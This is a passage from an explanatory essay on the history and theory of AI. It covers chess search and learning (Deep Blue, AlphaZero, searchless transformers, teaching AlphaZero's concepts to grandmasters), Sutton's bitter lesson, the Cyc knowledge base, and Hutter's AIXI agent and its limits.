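| Bring out a knight | Bring out a bishop | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
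| Queen takes pawn | Move elsewhere | +1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Queen takes pawn | Capture the queen | −8 | −10 | −9.0 |

A program that looked only at its own move would take the pawn. A program that looks one half-move further assumes that Black will pick the reply worst for White. The knight move is then worth 0.3 and the capture −9.0, so the program brings out the knight. The same method, called minimax, works in deeper trees. The program starts at the bottom and works back up, taking the highest value wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is.

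Alpha-beta search lets the program skip most of the tree and still get the same answer. After valuing the knight move at 0.3, the program examines the queen capture. If the first reply it tries is the one that wins the queen, it can drop the capture at once, because Black's other replies cannot make that move any better for White. With the moves in the best possible order, this reduces the ten half-move search from 590 trillion positions to about 50 million. Programs never get the order quite right, so programmers add many rules of thumb for choosing which moves to try first. They also make the search continue through any unfinished captures, since stopping halfway through an exchange gives absurd values like the 1.4 above.

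With unlimited computing power, a program would need no evaluation function, since it could follow every line to the end of the game. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10<sup>47</sup>. A machine that examined 200 million positions a second would need more than 10<sup>31</sup> years to get through them all.

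### Deep Blue and "brute force"

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. It examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each of which held 16 chips built only for chess. A single chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 together could in theory have reached about a billion, but it is hard to keep that many chips doing useful work on the same search tree.

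Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second to match Deep Blue. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for a human brain, so by his figures a machine with much less computing power than a person beat the world's best chess player.

Speed mattered in Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, which people often credit to brute-force computation rather than insight, but it had not been enough the year before. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (BYTE, July 1997) notes that the 1996 version lost despite examining 100 million positions a second, 33 million times Kasparov's rate of about three. IBM then doubled the speed, but it also improved the evaluation function and made it adjustable between games. It is therefore impossible to tell from the second match how much each change contributed.

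Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, calls speed "secondary" in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999). According to slides about the chip from Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, the aim was to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus extra terms for every known weakness of computer players. The finished evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features. Grandmasters helped the team refine it and prepare a library of opening moves.

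The best evidence that this knowledge mattered comes from a handicap test. Hsu's team slowed a single chip down by a factor of five to ten, and it still beat commercial programs for personal computers. With most of its speed advantage gone, the chip presumably won mainly because it judged positions better. "Brute force" therefore describes Deep Blue's search fairly well, but it leaves out the evaluation function, which people had spent years developing.

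Deep Blue learned very little on its own, and its builders understood it well. For any move, they could in principle trace the line of play the search expected and the features that gave the final position its value. But they could not predict its moves without running the search, and none of them could play as well as it did. They had a theory of how to play chess by computer, much as a calculator's designers have a theory of arithmetic.

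### Learning by self-play

Programs that learned to evaluate positions existed before Deep Blue's victory, but they were much weaker. Silver and colleagues describe NeuroChess, a neural network from 1995 that used 175 handwritten features and won 13% of its games against an ordinary free program. Twenty years later, a program called Giraffe learned by playing itself and reached the standard of an international master, one rank below grandmaster. Like NeuroChess, it relied on alpha-beta search and on inputs that a person had designed for chess, such as maps of which pieces attack each square.

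AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind announced in December 2017, used almost none of this. It had no library of openings, no values for the pieces and no human games to study. Its designers gave it the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. They also gave it a neural network whose inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board, a limit on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, which set how much it experimented.

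The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A search then improves on these estimates. In each step, called a simulation, the program follows a path down the tree of possible moves. It prefers moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. At the end of the path, the network evaluates the new position, and the program averages that value into its record for every move along the way. After 800 simulations, the moves it has tried most often are usually the best.

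Averaging suits a neural network better than minimax does. A network occasionally makes large errors, and minimax tends to pass the largest ones up to the root of the search tree, while averaging partly cancels them out.

Training repeats one cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, using 800 simulations for each move. Its weights are random at first, so it plays badly.
2. Each finished game gets a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
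3. Gradient descent, a procedure that changes the weights a little at a time to reduce an error, brings the network's value for each position closer to the final score, and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices.
4. The program plays new games with the adjusted weights.

For each position the error is:

error = (z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log p

Here z is the final score and v is the value the network predicted. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of the simulations that began with that move. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and a certain knight move a probability of 0.1. Of the search's 800 simulations, 480 then begin with the knight move, and the player wins the game. Training will push the value from 0.2 towards 1 and the probability from 0.1 towards 0.6.

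The cycle works because a search that looks ahead usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict what the search would choose, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves. The results of finished games keep the training tied to what wins, without anyone having to know why a move is good.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours and played 44 million games, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship and used methods similar to Deep Blue's. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

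Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that the fixed minute per move and other settings had put his program at a disadvantage. DeepMind later published a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Its lead was smaller than the first match suggested, but still clear.

AlphaZero examined nearly 900 times fewer positions, but that did not mean it used less computation. It played on four of Google's specialised chips, which could perform up to 4.6 billion simple operations for each position it examined. Training took far more computation. The 5,000 chips that generated the practice games had a combined top speed of about 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, above the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. These operations are simpler than the ones he counted, but the scale is similar. Deep Blue used its computing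 power mostly to look further ahead during a game, whereas AlphaZero's designers used most of theirs beforehand, to produce the knowledge that grandmasters had once supplied.

The same algorithm learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost no changes. It beat a champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method can be both general and strong, since the best chess and shogi programs had previously depended on techniques specific to each game. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that had learned chess could not play Go.

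The best programs still drew on human knowledge afterwards. Stockfish kept its very fast search and later added a small neural network, trained on the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used handwritten rules. In 2024 it was the strongest chess program in the world.

### Strong play without search

AlphaZero still searched during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a neural network could play without searching. Their network was a transformer, the type behind modern language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers.

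"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer trained to predict Stockfish 16's estimates of the chance of winning. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in every position from ten million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. To play, the transformer rates each legal move once and picks the highest-rated, without considering any reply.

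It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about as many as a version of AlphaZero that used search.

Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable. Because the transformer did not search, it could drift from one plan to another when several moves all looked certain to win, and never finish the game. The researchers therefore consulted Stockfish whenever the transformer gave each of its five best moves a more than 99% chance of winning,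 so its play in those positions did depend on search.

They also held a tournament that included well-known networks with and without their usual search. On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as many points as the opponent.

| Player | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero | 2418 | 2858 |
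| The 270-million transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | – | 2711 |

Search adds more than 400 points to both self-taught programs. The transformer is also about 400 points below its teacher, Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close that gap. The transformer's success shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, so it does not have to repeat the search in every game. But Stockfish did an enormous amount of searching to produce the training data, so the result does not show that good chess is possible without search.

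### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's designers knew how they had trained it, but they could not tell from its weights what it had learned about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network contains many human chess concepts, although it was not trained on human games. It might also contain ideas that no person had thought of.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such ideas. When the network processes a position, its units produce a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in those numbers and looked for patterns that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along inferior lines it had considered.

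The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it did better on new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts matched human games at least as well as they matched AlphaZero's own.

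Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

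| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to place a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, where it provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and only then retreats it to the grandmaster's chosen square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens the shelter around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

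Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it tested only four players, too few to show more. The players may also have improved simply because they had learned to expect strange moves. The researchers checked for such general improvement in the weaker AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, which helped much less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so how much the grandmasters learned about the particular concepts remains uncertain.

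The study appeared more than seven years after AlphaZero was beating the best programs, so nobody needed this understanding to build it. The understanding was also limited. The grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Even after the lessons, some of the best players in the world failed to find its move about half the time. The missing ideas may be hard to put into human terms at all. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level transformer represented familiar concepts fairly well, but that the deeper layers, which account for its better play, matched them much less closely.

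### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards such as winning a game. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from this history that general methods that use a great deal of computation eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, so they add what they know about the problem. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually others overtake them by using more search or more learning.

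Chess is the first example in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton wrote that many researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and that they "were not good losers" when Deep Blue won through deep search. He told a similar story about Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Deep Blue's 8,000 handwritten features make it an awkward example for him. It supports the weaker claim that a program with much more search and some knowledge beat programs that relied mainly on knowledge. AlphaZero fits the rule much better, since the program got stronger when its designers removed the expert knowledge. But the rule describes the long run, and someone in 1997 without access to thousands of specialised chips would have been right to ask a grandmaster for help.

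The main objection is that people still choose the methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who replied to Sutton within the month, pointed out that people designed the first layers of image-labelling networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. In his view, that human insight is the essence of the technique. AlphaZero relied on human insight too, since people decided that it should play against itself, combined its network with a search, and shaped the network like a board. Newer work also supports Brooks. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the Leela Chess Zero team adapted the transformer to chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that the result beats their own unadapted network of similar size while using less computation.

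Sutton had partly allowed for this. He accepted that vision networks have some built-in structure, and he wanted people to supply the methods by which a machine makes discoveries, but not the discoveries themselves. He thought the contents of minds were endlessly complex, which is close to Hanson's view that intelligence needs a mass of details, but he did not expect people to provide them. How much structure belongs in the method is still disputed. In chess, at least, the builders needed to understand the method very well but could do without most of what expert players know.

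### Why chess was not enough

Many early researchers chose chess because they thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play it well. McCarthy called it the fruit fly of AI, a simple case that might reveal general principles. He complained that the competition to build winning programs had spoiled it for this purpose, and compared the result to geneticists spending their time racing fruit flies.

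Deep Blue's knowledge was useful only in chess. Its evaluation function weighed pawns and kings, so it could not help with a task such as writing a letter. Silver and colleagues observe that adapting programs of this type to other problems takes a lot of human work. AlphaZero's method applies to more problems, but it depends on conditions that games meet unusually well. The rules are complete, so the program can work out exactly what each move does. Both players see the whole board. A game produces a clear result within minutes or less, and losing one does no harm.

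Few tasks outside games combine known rules, a clear score and the chance to practise millions of times. A medical program could not practise on 44 million patients in nine hours, as AlphaZero did with chess games, unless someone first built an accurate simulation of patients. A diplomat might wait years to find out whether a treaty was a good idea, and people might still disagree about the answer. DeepMind relaxed the first condition in 2020 with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of working them out from the rules. MuZero still needed huge amounts of practice and a clear score.

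Programs with more general abilities were at first much worse at chess. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from 2023 that could also write letters and answer questions about history, which neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero could do. It solved only 66.5% of their chess puzzles, far fewer than a transformer trained only on chess.

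## Cyc and AIXI: two attempts to write intelligence down

Deep Blue's designers could write down what they knew about chess. Two other projects tried to do something similar for intelligence in general. Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984, is an enormous collection of handwritten facts about everyday life, with programs that reason from them. A company built it and sold its services for decades. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a single equation for an agent that begins with no facts and learns whatever it needs, but nobody can build this agent.

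### Common sense by hand

Lenat was reacting to the brittleness of expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s. An expert system applied if-then rules that programmers had obtained from a specialist, and it worked well until a case fell slightly outside its subject. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes a hypothetical skin-disease program that, given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots, diagnoses measles.

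They thought programs needed more knowledge rather than cleverer reasoning. Their main evidence was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer cut them to 1,284,792. After the programmers added more chemistry and the rules for a second instrument, only one structure remained. A computer 43 million times faster might have searched all the candidates instead, but in 1965 it was easier to add chemists' knowledge to the program.

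Cyc was meant to write down everything that people know without thinking about it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to spend about ten years on this. They expected the work to speed up, because the staff could often make a new entry by copying and editing a similar old one.

Lenat (1995), in another article called *CYC*, gives examples of the facts the staff entered, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because every reader knows them, so the staff examined ordinary writing to find what it left unstated. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head is the horse's, and that if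 "roof" replaces "head", the roof is the barn's. Cyc therefore needs the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could while keeping it usually true, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads".

They wrote the facts in formal logic so that a program could combine them. The fact that people love their children looks like this:

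(∀x)(∀y) [is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y)]

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The line means that for every x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y.

Lenat and Marcus use this fact to answer a question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The argument runs:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves the girl.
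2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. Happy people smile, so the person is smiling.

The program finds this argument by assuming the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and combining facts until it reaches a contradiction.

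None of these rules is always true, since some parents don't love their children and some happy people don't smile. Cyc treats almost all of its rules as true by default and compares arguments for and against a conclusion. It also assigns rules to contexts. For example, the rule that you can see other people's noses but not their hearts holds in most situations, but not in total darkness or during heart surgery. These precautions matter most in long arguments. If every rule holds 99% of the time and the exceptions are unrelated, all the rules in a five-step argument hold about 95% of the time, compared with about 37% for a hundred-step argument. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc often produced arguments of about a hundred steps.

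### Two thousand person-years

By 1995 Cyc's staff had put in about 100 person-years of work and entered roughly a million rules. By 2023 the total was 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of rules. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules and $200 million, or about seven dollars a rule.

Cyc could use these rules to work out trillions of facts that nobody had entered, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. It could also print every step of an argument and the origin of every rule. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system at the Cleveland Clinic that used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it had picked each one.

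However, Lenat had intended the handwritten rules to give Cyc enough background to read ordinary text and learn the rest for itself, starting in the mid-1990s. This never happened on any significant scale. In 2023, a person still checked each rule before it went in. Cyc could turn its logic into stiff but readable English, though turning ordinary English into logic remained very hard.

Outsiders found the project difficult to judge because Cycorp, the company that took it over in 1995, published little about how well the system worked. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that secrecy may be one reason. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. Better testing might have made Cyc look stronger in its specialised jobs, but secrecy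 can't explain why it failed to start learning by itself, since Cycorp had full access to it.

Lenat had rejected learning from text as a "free-lunch" tactic. He argued that statistics could not show that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," but the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated." Language models, which learn from the statistics of text, now handle such sentences easily. He was right that the task takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, but wrong to conclude that people had to enter the first million rules by hand.

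### Did Cyc model intelligence or only knowledge?

Lenat and Feigenbaum would have rejected the distinction. They proposed the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. They argued that strategies for solving problems are themselves knowledge, and that a standard program can apply them. If so, a large enough Cyc would be a model of intelligence. Yudkowsky, by contrast, listed entering common-sense facts among the ways to avoid understanding intelligence.

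Cyc's later history gives some support to each side. The system originally had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle derive anything that followed from the rules. It was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and around 2013 the team quietly switched it off. By then, specialised programs did most of the reasoning. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations and another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they avoided such laborious reasoning, and often wrote another program based on the answer.

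Lenat could count those 1,100 programs as more knowledge, but that would make the hypothesis hard to refute, because any necessary method would count as knowledge once someone had written it down. People also had to keep supplying the methods. Cyc had no good general way to discover a fact or shortcut that nobody had given it, so it looks like a large model of what people know, with a much weaker account of how they learn it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that an AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge, but treats how to encode and use that knowledge as a separate question.

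Cyc's builders could read every step of its reasoning, so they understood its results better than the builders of almost any other AI understood theirs. This made Cyc easier to check and correct, but did not make it generally intelligent.

### An agent that starts with no knowledge

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues that early AI was wrong to build on logical deduction and should have started from learning. Logic and everyday facts play no direct part in his theory. He expects the agent to learn them if they help it.

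An agent is anything that observes and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures success. In chess the reward could be the final score, with 0 on every earlier move. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it does not know.

AIXI therefore needs hypotheses about the environment. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, had proposed treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis. A program remains a candidate as long as its output matches everything observed so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.

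Suppose an agent has seen a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A short program that repeats "01" forever produces them. So does a much longer program that stores all thousand digits, prints them, and then prints only zeros. Solomonoff's rule keeps both but gives nearly all the weight to the short one, so the agent expects the pattern to continue.

Hutter and his student Shane Legg used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence in 2007:

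Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or more exactly its complete rule for choosing actions.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

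The score is an average of the agent's performance across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Deep Blue would score close to zero because it can only play chess. The measure captures the idea that intelligence covers a range of tasks, but it includes far more than human work, and most of its environments are unlike anything a person has ever faced.

### How AIXI chooses an action

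AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. Hutter gives its rule in one line. Here the brackets after "argmax", "max" and each Σ contain what that operation ranges over:

a<sub>k</sub> = argmax(a<sub>k</sub>) Σ(o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>) … max(a<sub>m</sub>) Σ(o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>) [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ(q) 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

- k is the current cycle and m is the last one in the agent's life.
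- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward in a cycle.
- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that would produce exactly the observations and rewards o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> … o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub> in response to the actions a<sub>1</sub> … a<sub>m</sub>. A fixed general-purpose computer, which Hutter calls U, runs them.
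- "max" takes the highest value that any action can achieve, and "argmax" takes the action that achieves it.
- Σ adds up the possibilities.

The rule resembles minimax in chess, as Hutter points out, but it averages over the possible replies because the environment is not an opponent that picks the worst one.

For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and only three programs could be its environment:

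| Program | Length | Weight | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2 | 5 |

If the agent can press only once, it presses left, because the left button is worth 2 × 1/8 + 2 × 1/16 = 0.375 and the right button is worth 5 × 1/16 = 0.3125.

If it can press twice, it starts with the right button. A reward of 5 would prove that C is the environment, and the agent would press right again for a total of 10. A reward of 0 would rule out C, and the agent would switch to the left button, which pays 2 if the environment is B. This plan is worth 10 × 1/16 + 2 × 1/8 = 0.875. Starting with the left button is worth only 0.75, because a reward of 2 would leave B and C both possible, and the agent would do best to press left again. (The weights do not add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change which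 plan wins.)

Without being told to explore, the agent tries the riskier button because what it learns may be useful later, and it stops exploring on the last turn. If these were the only three environments, 0.875 would also be AIXI's Legg-Hutter score before scaling, and no other agent could score higher.

### Why nobody can run it

The real equation includes every program, and there are infinitely many. Some run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. A computer could keep improving its estimate of the best action by working through more programs, and its answer would eventually settle. But it would have no way to check whether the answer had settled yet, so it could not determine when to act.

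Hutter therefore also defined a limited version called AIXItl. It considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program chooses actions and estimates the reward they will bring. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate among those it can prove do not overestimate. The computation for each action grows roughly as t × 2<sup>l</sup>.

This table assumes that every program gets 1,000 steps, that each step takes one operation, and that AIXItl runs on the supercomputer LineShine:

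| Longest program allowed | Number of programs | Time for one action |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits, about 7 typed characters | 10<sup>18</sup> | 9 minutes |
| 100 bits, about 12 characters | 10<sup>30</sup> | 18 million years |
| 8,000 bits, 1,000 characters | 10<sup>2408</sup> | 10<sup>2385</sup> years |

A thousand characters is about twenty lines of code, while a network that learns to recognise objects takes about a hundred lines to define. A computer a thousand times faster would help very little, because it would allow programs only ten bits longer. AIXI is pure brute force. It needs no insight into any particular problem, but it requires a search that no physical computer could carry out.

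### Approximations and recent work

Hutter considered MC-AIXI-CTW, a program from about 2010, the most powerful approximation of AIXI so far. It reduces the computation needed for both of the demanding parts of the equation. It uses only hypotheses that predict what comes next from a limited stretch of recent history, and a technique from data compression lets it average over all of them efficiently. It also samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, as AlphaZero later did, instead of searching them all. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

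Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn the hundreds of 1980s arcade games in this way. Three years later DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, published an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. Hutter's theory had described the goal well, but DeepMind achieved it with a different method, training a neural network for each game instead of adding up programs weighted by their length.

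Researchers have continued to extend the theory. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) uses a form of the equation in which later rewards count for less, and develops a counterpart based on quantum information. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces reward with a more general utility function that rates whole histories of the agent's actions and observations, so an agent could value something other than a reward signal. The function must be continuous to guarantee that a best strategy exists, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the rating only slightly.

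*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that because an agent could in principle approach AIXI step by step, its intelligence should keep rising with more computation and data, given the right algorithms. But brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains, as the table above suggests. Progress therefore depends heavily on the right algorithms, which the equation does not provide.

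### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other if a translator is added to each program, so the length of the shortest program for a task differs between two languages by at most the size of the translator. Mathematicians often treat that difference as negligible, but a difference of 100 bits changes a weight in AIXI by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

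In the button example, a single extra bit would change the agent's choice. If program C were 5 bits long instead of 4, its weight would fall to 1/32. Starting with the right button would then be worth 0.5625 and starting with the left 0.625, so the agent would press left and never find out about the reward of 5.

Experience does not always correct a bad choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results by Jan Leike, Hutter and others showing that some universal weightings prevent AIXI from ever learning to act well. For instance, a language could give a very short program to a world where departing from one dull routine ends all reward forever. An agent that believed this would stick to the routine and never collect the evidence against it. One remedy is deliberate exploration. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights,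 acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again.

The remedy helps the agent learn, but the Legg-Hutter score also depends on the language. Two researchers using different languages could rank the same two machines in opposite orders, and the theory provides no way to decide which ranking is right. Hutter calls AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined", but this is true only after someone has chosen U.

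### A machine outside its own world

Hutter asks, but does not answer, whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, including parts of its own algorithm. There is a strong reason to think it is not. All of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that a computer can run, and AIXI itself is not such a program, so none of its hypotheses can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI.

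The limited version has a similar problem. A short program might describe AIXItl, but running that program for one cycle would take about 2<sup>l</sup> times longer than AIXItl allows any program to run, so AIXItl can't work out what it will do by simulating itself.

The equation also treats the agent as separate from the environment, sending actions in and getting observations and rewards back. It assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action until the last cycle. A real robot's computer is part of the world, and someone could switch it off, damage it or change its program. AIXI could learn that certain actions lead to low rewards, but it cannot represent the possibility that an action will change the calculation it uses to choose.

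AIXI's designer has an explicit theory of intelligence, but the machine he describes does not itself contain an adequate model of intelligence. Cyc does slightly better because its language can express what its reasoning programs are meant to do and why, although it has no general theory of learning or action.

Some researchers are trying to repair the theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends it to agents that are part of the world they predict. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, which is especially useful when it meets other agents that are trying to predict it. The extended theory is still idealised, and it does not reduce the computation AIXI needs.

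### Should a simple theory of intelligence exist?

Hutter thinks intelligence can be described by simple rules, at least in the case of ideal rational behaviour. He grants that human intelligence is probably messy, but simple rules can produce very complicated results. Repeating the step z → z<sup>2</sup> + c generates endlessly detailed fractals, and all of chemistry follows from a compact theory of electrons and light. He sees no reason in advance why intelligence should be different, and offers AIXI as an example.

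Michael Nielsen reaches a more cautious conclusion in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He asks how much information it takes to specify a human brain. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, or 250 million bits at two bits per position. Nielsen guesses that half of these bits concern the brain. That 125 million bits is equivalent to about 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles. No one person could master that much, but a large group might. A list of all the connections in a brain would take roughly half a billion times as much information, so the genes can't contain one and must instead specify general principles by which a brain grows and learns.

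Nielsen's figure leaves out everything that humans share with chimpanzees, which may include most of what makes either species intelligent. But even the entire human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, roughly ten million times fewer than the list of connections. The more serious weakness is that a genome does not produce an intelligent adult by itself. It also takes a body and years of experience, which supply much of what the adult knows. The estimate therefore suggests that the starting principles are fairly compact, but the finished mind could still contain Hanson's mass of details.

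An experiment on ferrets also points to common principles. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported that it had rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a rough version of the structure found in the visual cortex, and the animals could learn to use it to respond to lights. The same tissue can apparently learn quite different jobs. But the tests measured only very crude vision, so the region may not have learned the new job well.

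The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held the opposite view. The brain has hundreds of regions with different designs, and he thought intelligence came from this diversity. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote. Nielsen replies that different structures can have a common cause, just as gravity explains the motions of both planets and comets. That is possible, but nobody has found such a cause for the brain. Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines. He still thinks researchers should work as if it were possible, because optimists try more things.

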